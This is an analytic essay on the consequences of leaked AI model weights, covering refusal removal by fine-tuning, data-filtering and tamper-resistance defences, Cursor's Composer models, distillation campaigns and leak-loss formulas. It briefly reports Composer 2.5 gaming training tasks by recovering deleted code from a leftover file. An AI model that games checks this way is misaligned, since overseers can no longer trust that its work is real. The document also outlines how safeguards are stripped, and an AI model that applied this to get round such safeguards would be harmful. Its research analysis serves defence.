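Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), argue that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. On this view, further training on a few examples can restore an ability that seemed to be gone.

The refusal experiments fit this explanation well. Ten examples could not have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo how to carry out hundreds of different harmful instructions, so it must already have had most of that knowledge.

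Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. It makes successful behaviour more common, so it can work on a task that the model solves only occasionally. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*k*, which is 95% for 300 attempts. The model has the ability in some sense, but the ability is so unreliable that most users would never see it. Training that raises the success rate to 90% would make the ability useful, even if the model learned no new technique.

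Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker searching published code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, since nobody would see the failures. Someone attacking a live company network would probably get caught long before the last attempt, so training the model to succeed reliably would help that attacker as much as giving it a new ability.

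The simulated networks were a different problem, because the model never completed an attack there without hints. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if no attempt earns a reward. A trainer can start with easier tasks or reward partial progress, but either approach takes suitable tasks and expert work. Similarly, knowledge that the model never encountered in training has to come from new data or the prompt.

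How much a developer keeps after a leak depends partly on whether an improvement uses ability hidden in the model or requires new ability. Hidden ability leaks with the weights, and outsiders may find ways to use it later. To add new ability, they need their own data, computing power and skill, and the developer usually has the advantage there. Often no one can tell in advance which kind a given improvement will need. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes hidden capabilities in open-weight models as poorly understood.

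### Making weights harder to retrain

Removing a model's refusals reveals much less if the model never learned dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They removed documents related to biological threats using keyword lists and, for one version, a trained classifier. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 10% of all documents. Even the more elaborate filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

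The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models protected only after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated the protections added after pretraining.

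In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can afford 100 steps can probably afford thousands more. They think good training material would be the bigger obstacle, since the public data and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. But an attacker might not need material of that quality, or might find it already published. The experiment does not show how much more training would have broken the protection.

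Filtering also doesn't stop someone from putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, did prevent the models from using the summaries this way. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the missing information. A person who has to find the information first gets less help from the model, though it could still explain or apply what they found.

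These models were small and less capable than others of the same size, and the researchers tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions. Scores on such questions can be misleading, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but the rest still measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

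Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount. Filtering also suits facts better than general behaviour or skills. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing offensive text has not reliably made models harder to turn offensive. Hacking is presumably also hard to filter out, because it uses much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

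Other researchers have looked for stronger ways to filter training data, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They compared this with RMU, a method that tries to make a finished model forget a subject. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, undoing their most effective filter took 13 times as much training as undoing RMU.

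In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then added occasional training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They measured the protection by counting how many tokens of medical papers a model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained without any filtering.

| Model size, in weights | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Word-level filtering | DETER |
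|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

DETER made the largest model about 20 times harder to retrain than document filtering did. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models if the trend continues. But retraining still took only 2.09 million tokens, which is about 0.01% of the model's original training text, or perhaps a few hundred research papers. An attacker could gather that much in an afternoon. The figure is not directly comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens, because they tested how well the model answered questions rather than how well it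 predicted text.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests another approach, which prepares a model so that harmful fine-tuning works less well. This approach slows the attack but does not prevent it, and stronger protection reduces the model's general performance. Hossain and colleagues point out that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while independent testers find that the best defences hold for only several hundred.

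Models trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of text may behave differently. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. Nobody knows how capable Evo 2 would have been without the filtering, so it is unclear how much of the protection the fine-tuning undid.

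All these defences have to be in the weights before the leak. A developer that offers its model only through its own service may not want to remove useful knowledge from it to guard against theft. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer filters the training data and lets trusted customers consult the missing material in a separate database, which someone who stole only the weights would not have.

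### Base models and finished models

A base model has no refusals, and a finished model's refusals may cost less than $200 to remove, so refusals give the public little protection whichever one outsiders get. Hossain and colleagues found that one type became harmful somewhat more easily in the Llama 3 family and the other in the Qwen3 family, so neither looks generally safer.

A finished model gives outsiders much more capability than a base model because it includes the developer's reinforcement learning, the work of the experts who wrote its training tasks, and the results of many failed attempts. Someone with only a base model has to repeat this work. Basic instruction training is cheap, as InstructGPT and then Alpaca and Vicuna showed, but matching a leading model's ability to reason and use tools takes much more work.

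Outsiders also have more to gain from a base model. Wallace and colleagues did not expect dramatic general improvement in gpt-oss because it had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Their results are therefore little evidence of how much a well-equipped group could improve a base model without that training. Unlike a hobbyist, a rival laboratory that obtained such a model could apply its usual post-training, using its own data and software, and might end up with something close to a finished product.

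A developer may also have internal versions of a model that are more useful to an attacker than the product it sells. OpenAI had a version of o3 that did not refuse, and its researchers created but did not release versions of gpt-oss trained for biology and hacking. A thief who took files like these would not need to remove refusals and would also get the specialist training. After a break-in, a developer therefore needs to know which version of the model the intruder copied.

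### How testers differ from people with a leaked model

Wallace and colleagues probably had better tools than most people who might obtain a leaked model. They knew how OpenAI had trained gpt-oss and could use its software, specialist data and stronger models. A criminal group with the same budget might achieve much less. A state laboratory or a large AI company could achieve about as much, and might have better data on weapons or hacking than OpenAI did.

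The tests also left out things that a determined group could try. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools, and their hacking data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They did not train the model further on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that such pretraining might help more than reinforcement learning. O'Brien and colleagues say that their attacks show only the minimum that an attacker could achieve. Someone with more skill or patience may still break a defence that survives such a test.

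Experiments that remove a model's safeguards usually stop once the model gives harmful answers, but a real attacker needs answers that are correct and work in the real world. A high rate of harmful answers may therefore overstate the danger, because some of those answers would be useless. An experiment can also understate the danger if the model does badly on a test but would be valuable to an expert who could correct its mistakes.

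A research team works on a model for a few weeks or months and publishes its results, but someone with a leaked copy can keep it for years and try each new fine-tuning method as it appears. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest leaving a safety margin by starting protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

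## What outsiders have built on other developers' weights

Few people have had a leaked model, and fewer have published what they did with it. Companies that build products on open-weight models provide better evidence of what outsiders can do with someone else's weights, because they start from the same kind of files a thief would have, and some report how much training they added and how much it helped.

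### Composer 2

Cursor, a US company, makes software that lets programmers hand coding tasks to an AI model. In March 2026 it launched its own model, Composer 2, and people soon reported that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Both companies confirmed this. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described its access to K2.5 as part of "an authorized commercial partnership".

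Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains the training. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Cursor chose it partly for its running cost and partly for how well it predicted Cursor's own code. The company then trained it further in three steps:

1. It continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code, at first in passages of up to 32,000 tokens and later in passages of up to 256,000.
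2. It fine-tuned the model briefly on worked examples of coding tasks.
3. It used reinforcement learning on a large set of programming problems. The model made several attempts at each problem, using the same tools that it would have in Cursor's product, and the training software rewarded the better attempts.

Cursor compared the result with K2.5 on three tests. SWE-bench Multilingual consists mostly of isolated bug fixes, and Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of tasks. Cursor made the third test, CursorBench, from its engineers' work.

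| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | None | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |

How much the training helped depends on whether one uses Cursor's or Moonshot's score for K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than K2.5 did in Cursor's tests, but only 0.7 points higher than the K2.5 score Moonshot reported. K2.5 may have worked less well with Cursor's software than with Moonshot's. Cursor itself describes the two models as similar on this test. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is at least 10.9 points with either score.

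The largest gain, 25 points, is on Cursor's own test. Composer 2 had an advantage there because it had trained in the environment Cursor used for the test. But customers use the model in that environment too, so the gain may fairly reflect how much the product improved. The tasks were also closer to ordinary work than those in public tests. The median solution changed 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench.

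Cursor's results also suggest that reinforcement learning taught the model to solve some tasks it could not solve before, rather than only making it more reliable at tasks it could already solve. Training raised both the model's average success rate and how often it solved a task at least once in several attempts. If training had only made the model repeat solutions it could already find, the first measure would have risen while the second stayed about the same. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a solution that the model used to find once in 300 attempts would look new in a test that allowed only a few.

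### Composer 2.5 and the cost of keeping up

Cursor's next model is a better test of the snapshot argument because Cursor started again from the same copy of K2.5, so the starting weights included none of Moonshot's later work. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, harder tasks and new training methods.

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
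|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| CursorBench 3.1, with harder tasks | 52.2% | 63.2% | 61.6% to 64.8% | 59.2% to 64.3% |

K2.5 had scored 47.3% on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's tests, so outsiders added 22 points to the score of a fixed base model. By then the base model was far behind the best closed models at programming, but the model Cursor made from it was level with Opus 4.7 and trailed GPT-5.5 on only one of the three tests. Cursor made these comparisons itself, using the closed developers' own figures for the two public tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, provides some independent support. It reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task.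 That index measures a model together with its scaffolding, so part of the result is due to Cursor's software.

Cursor says on its product page that the additional training behind this improvement took 85% of all the computation that went into Composer 2.5. If the other 15% was Moonshot's, Cursor used almost six times as much computation as Moonshot had used on the base (0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7). Cursor does not explain on the page how it calculated the 85%. Even so, this training was far more extensive than the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues studied, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

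The figure also puts a rough limit on what Moonshot's weights were worth to Cursor. Using them saved Cursor about 15% of the computation, as well as the data and research that Moonshot had put into them. A company that steals a base model and trains it on this scale still has to pay for most of the finished product, and if it can't, its model will stay much closer to the one it stole.

Besides money, Cursor needed huge numbers of programming problems, and generated many of them automatically. In one method, a model removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests then check whether the rebuilt feature works. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. It cheated on some of them, in one case by recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover file, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch this.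 So outsiders can generate some of the training data they lack, if they have skilled staff to check what the model is learning.

Cursor also trained Composer entirely for programming, and its scores don't measure whether it improved at medicine, law or conversation. That narrow focus is little reassurance to a developer that earns much of its money from programmers, but Composer's programming results don't show that an old model can keep up in other fields.

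### What a thief would have to do without

Cursor had Moonshot's permission, which helped it use an outside hosting company. It ran part of the reinforcement learning on Fireworks AI's computers in the US and Europe. After each training step, it sent Fireworks the changes to the weights, which it could compress to a few gigabytes. A hosting company would presumably turn away a customer it knew had stolen the model, so a thief would need enough chips of their own or a host that did not ask where the model came from.

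Documentation matters too. K2.5 sends each token through a few of its experts. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the software that ran the model and the software that trained it could choose different experts for the same token, which made training less reliable. To address this, Cursor recorded the experts chosen when the model ran and made the training software use the same ones. Engineers who had only the leaked files would meet similar problems and could not ask the model's developer about them.

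Cursor also trains Composer on customers' reactions to its work, releasing improved versions as often as several times a day. Someone who keeps a stolen model secret can't do this because they have no customers. If they sell it openly, people may work out where it came from, as they did with Composer 2.

For all these reasons, a criminal group could probably do less with a leaked model than Cursor did in building Composer. A state or a large AI company might be able to do more. It might have more chips than Cursor had, and if it had stolen a leading closed model, it would be starting from a better base than K2.5.

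### Old weights and new frontier models

Outsiders may be able to build good products on someone else's weights without being able to build the next leading model. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), a set of case studies of models similar to GPT-3, Ben Cottier found that published weights did more to help people develop applications than to help them build new frontier models. A frontier model usually needs a larger or better design and a new round of pretraining, and older weights don't provide the chips or engineers for that work.

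Cursor's plans after Composer 2.5 fit this finding. It had reached the frontier of programming by building on Moonshot's K2.5 weights, but to go further it sought more computing power. With SpaceXAI, the AI company formerly called xAI, it began training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total computation, instead of trying to get the same improvement from K2.5. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 for $60 billion, and Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* reports that the deal gave Cursor the computing capacity to build better models.

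Cottier's cases come from a time when pretraining accounted for nearly all of a language model's training. Developers now put much more computation into later stages, and Composer 2.5 shows that an outsider can put most of the computation into those stages, starting from another developer's base model. It is therefore harder to distinguish an application from a frontier model than it was in 2022. An outsider that has mastered reinforcement learning can compete with the leading developers in a chosen field without pretraining its own model.

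### After Meta stopped updating Llama

The end of the Llama series is close to a test of what happens when outsiders keep old weights but get no new versions. Meta published new Llama models for about two years, from 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025. In April 2026 it released their successor, Muse Spark, only as a hosted service. Anyone who had built on Llama could keep using their copies, much like someone with a leaked copy, but could no longer expect a better model from Meta to download.

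Losing the updates would have mattered little if builders had kept training Llama 4 and stayed competitive, but if they moved to other models, the updates were worth something to them. Monthly counts of Llama downloads and new derivatives, from well before April 2026 until well after it, would be the best way to tell. These counts would need careful interpretation, since automated systems download the same files repeatedly and a decline may have begun before Muse Spark.

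The evidence on individual companies points to other suppliers. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated American companies' use of Chinese models and published their findings in November 2026. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees attributed the growth in use to cost, freedom to customise, and near-frontier performance. They also found no American open-weight model that could compete at the price and performance customers wanted. According to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*, Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, and the delivery company DoorDash has used several Chinese models.

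This doesn't establish that Meta's decision drove anyone away. Cursor launched Composer 2 in March, so it had chosen Kimi over Llama before Muse Spark came out. Other companies may also have preferred Chinese models because they were better or cheaper than Llama 4, regardless of Meta's decision. At most, this shows that companies with a choice did not build on an ageing model just because they already had it.

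A developer whose model has leaked makes the old copy less attractive by keeping later versions private, because builders want an up-to-date base. But builders who give up the old copy may switch to models from Alibaba or Moonshot rather than to the developer's paid service. Keeping its next model private therefore protects the developer's sales only to the extent that nobody else publishes an adequate substitute.

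Builders may also stop using a supplier's models for political reasons. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor could keep running K2.5, because Moonshot cannot take it back, but a company with American customers and government contracts may decide that using a model causes too much trouble. Leaked weights would carry a similar stigma and add legal risk.

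A developer can withdraw a hosted model far more easily than weights that others already hold. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November 2026. It granted a temporary extension that day, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### Distillation as a way to refresh an old copy

According to the snapshot argument, the developer's updates and successor models never reach the people who hold a leaked copy. That is true of the weights. But a developer that sells access to a successor has to send its answers to customers, and anyone who can get those answers can train an old model on them. It would work like this:

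1. The holder writes a large number of prompts that call for the skill they want, such as finding the cause of a software bug.
2. They send the prompts to the successor model through ordinary customer accounts and save the answers.
3. They discard answers that fail a check. For code, this can be as simple as running it.
4. They fine-tune the old copy on the answers that are left.

In 2023, the Alpaca and Vicuna teams used distillation on a small scale when they trained Meta's LLaMA on answers from OpenAI's models. Large-scale distillation uses far more data, but at an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, a billion tokens would cost only $25,000. Someone who holds leaked weights can repeat the training each time the developer releases a better model.

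American developers say that other companies are already distilling their models on a large scale, though the companies they accuse are training their own models, not stolen ones. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation campaigns. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini.

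In April the White House accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said distillation let these groups release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and could also strip out guardrails.

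### The advisory of September 2026

The most detailed public accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The three US agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

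| Company | What the agencies say it did |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Used answers from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its models at software engineering and customer service |
| MiniMax | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 |
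| StepFun | Used Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4 at coding and at working as an agent |
| Z.AI | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 |

The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' model development. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data by distillation.

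Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These errors are a reason not to rely on every entry, but they don't disprove the general accusation.

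The accused companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, rejected the claims as a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry".

Outside researchers had already argued about Kratsios's claim that Moonshot distilled Fable 5. He made it in July, days after K3 came out. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that K3 introduced itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but it does not show how Moonshot got the text, since people post Claude's answers all over the internet. Researchers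 quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of published evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations.

At least one US company has done this too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models.

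### How much of a successor distillation can copy

If the accusations are broadly right, a competitor can reproduce much of what a successor model can do, even though the developer keeps the weights. The competitor needs to collect enough of the successor's answers and have a good enough model to train on them. Someone with a leaked copy of the earlier model would have such a model, possibly one built on the same base as the successor.

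Distillation still gives an outsider less than a copy of the weights would, because it captures only what the distiller thought to ask about and not everything the model learned. K3 also remained behind the model that Moonshot allegedly distilled. The Insider reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks but not Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and a large company's own research behind it, so its results are weak evidence of how far a small group could improve an old leaked model through distillation.

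Distillation probably does more to erode a developer's commercial lead than to spread dangerous abilities. The developer can refuse requests for help with weapons or attacks, so a distiller gets fewer such answers to train on. This may be one reason British and American government testers found K3 far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking. But refusals cannot completely keep hacking skills from a distiller, because those skills overlap so much with ordinary programming.

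### What the developer can still do

Unlike someone with a leaked file, a distiller has to keep using the developer's service, so the developer has repeated chances to notice and stop them. The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns, alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share what they find with one another and with cloud providers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of these patterns, such as accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike.

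Closing one fraudulent account removes only a tiny part of a distiller's campaign, since Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account. According to the agencies, the companies spread requests across many premium subscriptions and go through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from. When a developer blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another. Stricter identity checks would make replacement accounts harder to get, but would somewhat inconvenience other customers.

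Altering the answers could be more effective because the distiller may not notice that it is paying for worse training data. A developer can limit how much reasoning it shows, vary the style of its answers, or quietly send suspicious requests to a weaker model. But the agencies say that the Chinese companies already test the quality of what they receive to detect such measures, and a developer that wrongly suspects a customer will give that customer worse service than they paid for.

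The surest defence against distillation is to restrict who can use the new model. Outsiders cannot distil a model that the developer uses only internally, and a few dozen vetted companies are much easier to monitor than millions of users. But the developer then gives up most of the revenue the model could have earned. AACS LA faced an easier choice, because a studio could sell a new disc to everybody and still hope that the old keys would not open it. A developer that sells access to its new model to everybody also gives outsiders outputs they can use to improve the old one.

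## Formal models and scenarios of weight theft

How much a developer loses from a leak depends mainly on how often leaks happen, how quickly a model loses its commercial value, and how fast outsiders can improve their copy. Too few leading models have leaked for anyone to measure all three. But a formula that Felten and Halderman developed for AACS shows how the frequency of leaks and the loss of value combine, and a second short formula can cover outsiders' improvements. The most detailed account of theft by a state is a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters wrote as their best guess about the near future.

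### The AACS formula

In a post on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten and Halderman described the contest between film studios and attackers as a game. They defined the value of AACS, the copy protection on film discs, as the studios' revenue if it were unbreakable minus their revenue if it had no effect. For an AI developer, the equivalent is the value of keeping a model exclusive. The value of AACS can be negative because copy protection also annoys honest customers, and a rational studio would then sell unprotected discs.

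The game has four rules:

- A disc earns most of its protected value soon after release. The rate falls exponentially with a time constant *L*, so the disc has earned 63% of the total after a time *L* and 86% after 2*L*.
- A single attacker cracks a new player every *C* days on average. The chance is the same every day, however long ago the last success was.
- The attacker can use a cracked player to wipe out the remaining protected value of every disc already released.
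- Using the player gives it away. The studios can then revoke its keys, and discs made after that are safe until the next crack.

If the attacker uses every cracked player at once, a short calculation gives the share of the value that the studios keep:

1. The share of its value that a disc earns around time *t* is (1/*L*) e^(−*t*/*L*).
2. The chance that the attacker has not cracked a new player by then is e^(−*t*/*C*).
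3. Multiplying the two and adding up over all times from zero to infinity gives ∫ (1/*L*) e^(−*t*/*L*) e^(−*t*/*C*) d*t* = (1/*L*) ÷ (1/*L* + 1/*C*) = *C*/(*C* + *L*).

The studios therefore keep half the value if *C* equals *L*, and their share falls as cracks become more frequent. Felten and Halderman also solved the harder version, in which both sides choose their best strategy, and found that the studios keep about the same fraction.

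They had no good data for either number. They guessed that *C* would be weeks and *L* would be months, which was bad news for AACS. With *C* at three weeks and *L* at 13, for example, the studios would keep 19%. One commenter noticed that no film on Billboard's DVD sales chart had been there for more than five weeks, and put *L* at two or three weeks instead. If both numbers are three weeks, the share rises to 50%.

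Another commenter pointed out that the formula gives zero for DVDs, whose encryption anyone could break at any time, yet the studios plainly still thought the encryption was worth having. He thought the formula left out hassle. If copying is awkward or legally risky enough, most people won't bother, even after the protection has been broken. This objection matters even more for AI models, because running one is much harder than playing a film.

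### Why attackers wait and owners may not revoke

The attacker does best to hold back a new key for a while after each revocation. Suppose the studios release one disc a week and *L* is 13 weeks. An attacker who uses a key one week after a revocation destroys about the value of one new disc and then loses the key. After eight weeks, the same key would destroy the value of six new discs, rather than eight, because the older discs have already earned part of their value. Waiting much longer gains little, because old discs lose value almost as fast as new ones add it. Felten and Halderman called this waiting period the release window, and its best length depends on both *C* and *L*.

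In their model, the attacker rarely gains from stockpiling keys, because the attacker only wants to reduce the studios' revenue. SlySoft apparently did keep a key in reserve, but it wanted its program to keep working for its customers.

The studios sometimes do better if a cracked player's device keys are not revoked. An earlier Princeton CITP post considers an attacker who keeps those keys secret but posts the title keys of a few films every week. Suppose AACS LA finds out which player it is. If it revokes the device keys, it protects new films, but the attacker no longer has a reason to keep the keys secret and will publish them, which exposes every old disc. If it does nothing, the attacker continues to release a few films at a time and the rest stay protected. So AACS LA should not revoke the keys when the old discs this would expose are worth more than the new ones it would protect.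 An attacker who understands this will release films just slowly enough to avoid revocation.

One reader doubted that the studios would ever face this choice, since they earn most of a film's revenue in the first weeks and have little reason to protect old discs. The events of 2007 did not show whether this was right, because hobbyists published the keys before AACS LA could decide.

The case for waiting applies well to the theft of model weights. An intruder who has found a way into a developer's systems may be able to use it only once, and a better model will probably be available in a few months. The absence of a known theft is therefore weaker evidence of good security than it seems.

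The case for not revoking applies less well to stolen weights. A developer that discovers a secret thief might hesitate to accuse them in public, because a thief with nothing left to hide could publish the weights. But unlike AACS LA, the developer doesn't have to choose between its old model and its new ones. It can close the thief's way in without announcing it. A state that stole the weights would also have a reason not to publish them, since that would give the model to its rivals.

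### Putting numbers on leaked weights

Felten and Halderman were not writing about AI, and nobody knows how often thieves will obtain leading models, so the figures here only illustrate how the formula behaves. An *L* of six months is a reasonable starting point because open-weight models have recently taken about three to seven months to match closed ones.

| Average time between leaks | Share kept if *L* is 3 months | Share kept if *L* is 6 months | Share kept if *L* is 12 months |
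|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 12 months | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 24 months | 89% | 80% | 67% |

If *L* is six months, a developer that suffers a leak every two years on average keeps 80% of its models' exclusive value. If leaks come every three months, it keeps 33%. A developer loses less to leaks if its models go out of date quickly, but it also has less time to earn money from each one.

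When a model leaks at time *t* after release, the developer loses the share of its exclusive value that was still to come, which is e^(−*t*/*L*). With *L* = 6 months, the developer loses about 72% of that value if the leak comes two months after release, 37% after six months, and 14% after a year. The leak does not reduce the successor model's value. If the developer releases four equally valuable models in two years and one of them leaks after two months, the developer loses 18% of their combined exclusive value.

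These results depend on several assumptions, and most of them fit weights badly.

| Assumption | How it fits leaked weights | Effect on the developer's estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| A leak wipes out all remaining exclusive value | Badly, since many customers won't run a leaked model | Too high |
| Every release is worth the same | Badly in a fast-growing market | Too high |
| A leak does not affect later releases | Badly if the successor shares a base model or outsiders keep training | Too low |
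| Leaks come at a constant average rate | Badly, since developers tighten security after a theft | Could be either |
| Value fades smoothly | Roughly, though it can drop suddenly when a rival releases a better model | Could be either |

Leaked models are a hassle to use, so some of the exclusive value may survive a leak. If a share *s* survives, the developer keeps (*C* + *sL*)/(*C* + *L*). Suppose half survives because business customers want a legal model with support and no hardware to manage. Then a developer with a leak every three months keeps 67% of the value instead of 33%, and a single leak after two months costs 36% instead of 72%. A thief who keeps the theft secret and uses the copy only for their own purposes may not reduce the developer's sales.

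Growth also makes a single leak less important. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The AI blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. When revenue grows this fast, the next model is worth far more than the one that leaked. Zvi still found the quarter disappointing, partly because Anthropic's models had compared badly with its rivals' for a while. So a model can lose much of its commercial edge within months without any leak.

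The formula also measures only the developer's revenue, so a high percentage in the table says nothing about how safe the public is.

### When outsiders keep training

The assumption that a leak leaves later releases untouched is the one most likely to hide a large loss. Suppose the leaked model was the developer's best on the day it escaped. Afterwards the developer's models improve at a rate of *g* index points a year, and outsiders improve the copy at *r* points a year. After *t* years, the developer is ahead by:

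gap = (*g* − *r*) × *t*

The snapshot falls behind only if *g* is larger than *r*. Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year at the frontier, which gives these results:

| Outsiders' rate, in points a year | Developer's lead after one year | Developer's lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 28 |
| 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | 3 points behind | 6 points behind |

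A one-off improvement has a much smaller effect. If outsiders raise the copy's score by 5 points soon after the leak, for example by giving it better tools, and then stop, the developer needs 5/14 of a year, or about four months, to make up the difference. If the outsiders also keep improving the copy by 7 points a year, the developer needs almost nine months.

The developer has to pull ahead of outsiders, not just catch up, because customers need a reason to pay. In early 2026, closed models were on average 8 points ahead of open-weight ones, and their developers had no trouble selling them. If a developer needs an 8-point lead, it takes about seven months to build one when outsiders do nothing. It takes 11 months if outsiders make a one-off gain of 5 points, and 22 if they also keep improving by 7 points a year. If *r* equals *g*, the developer never reaches that lead.

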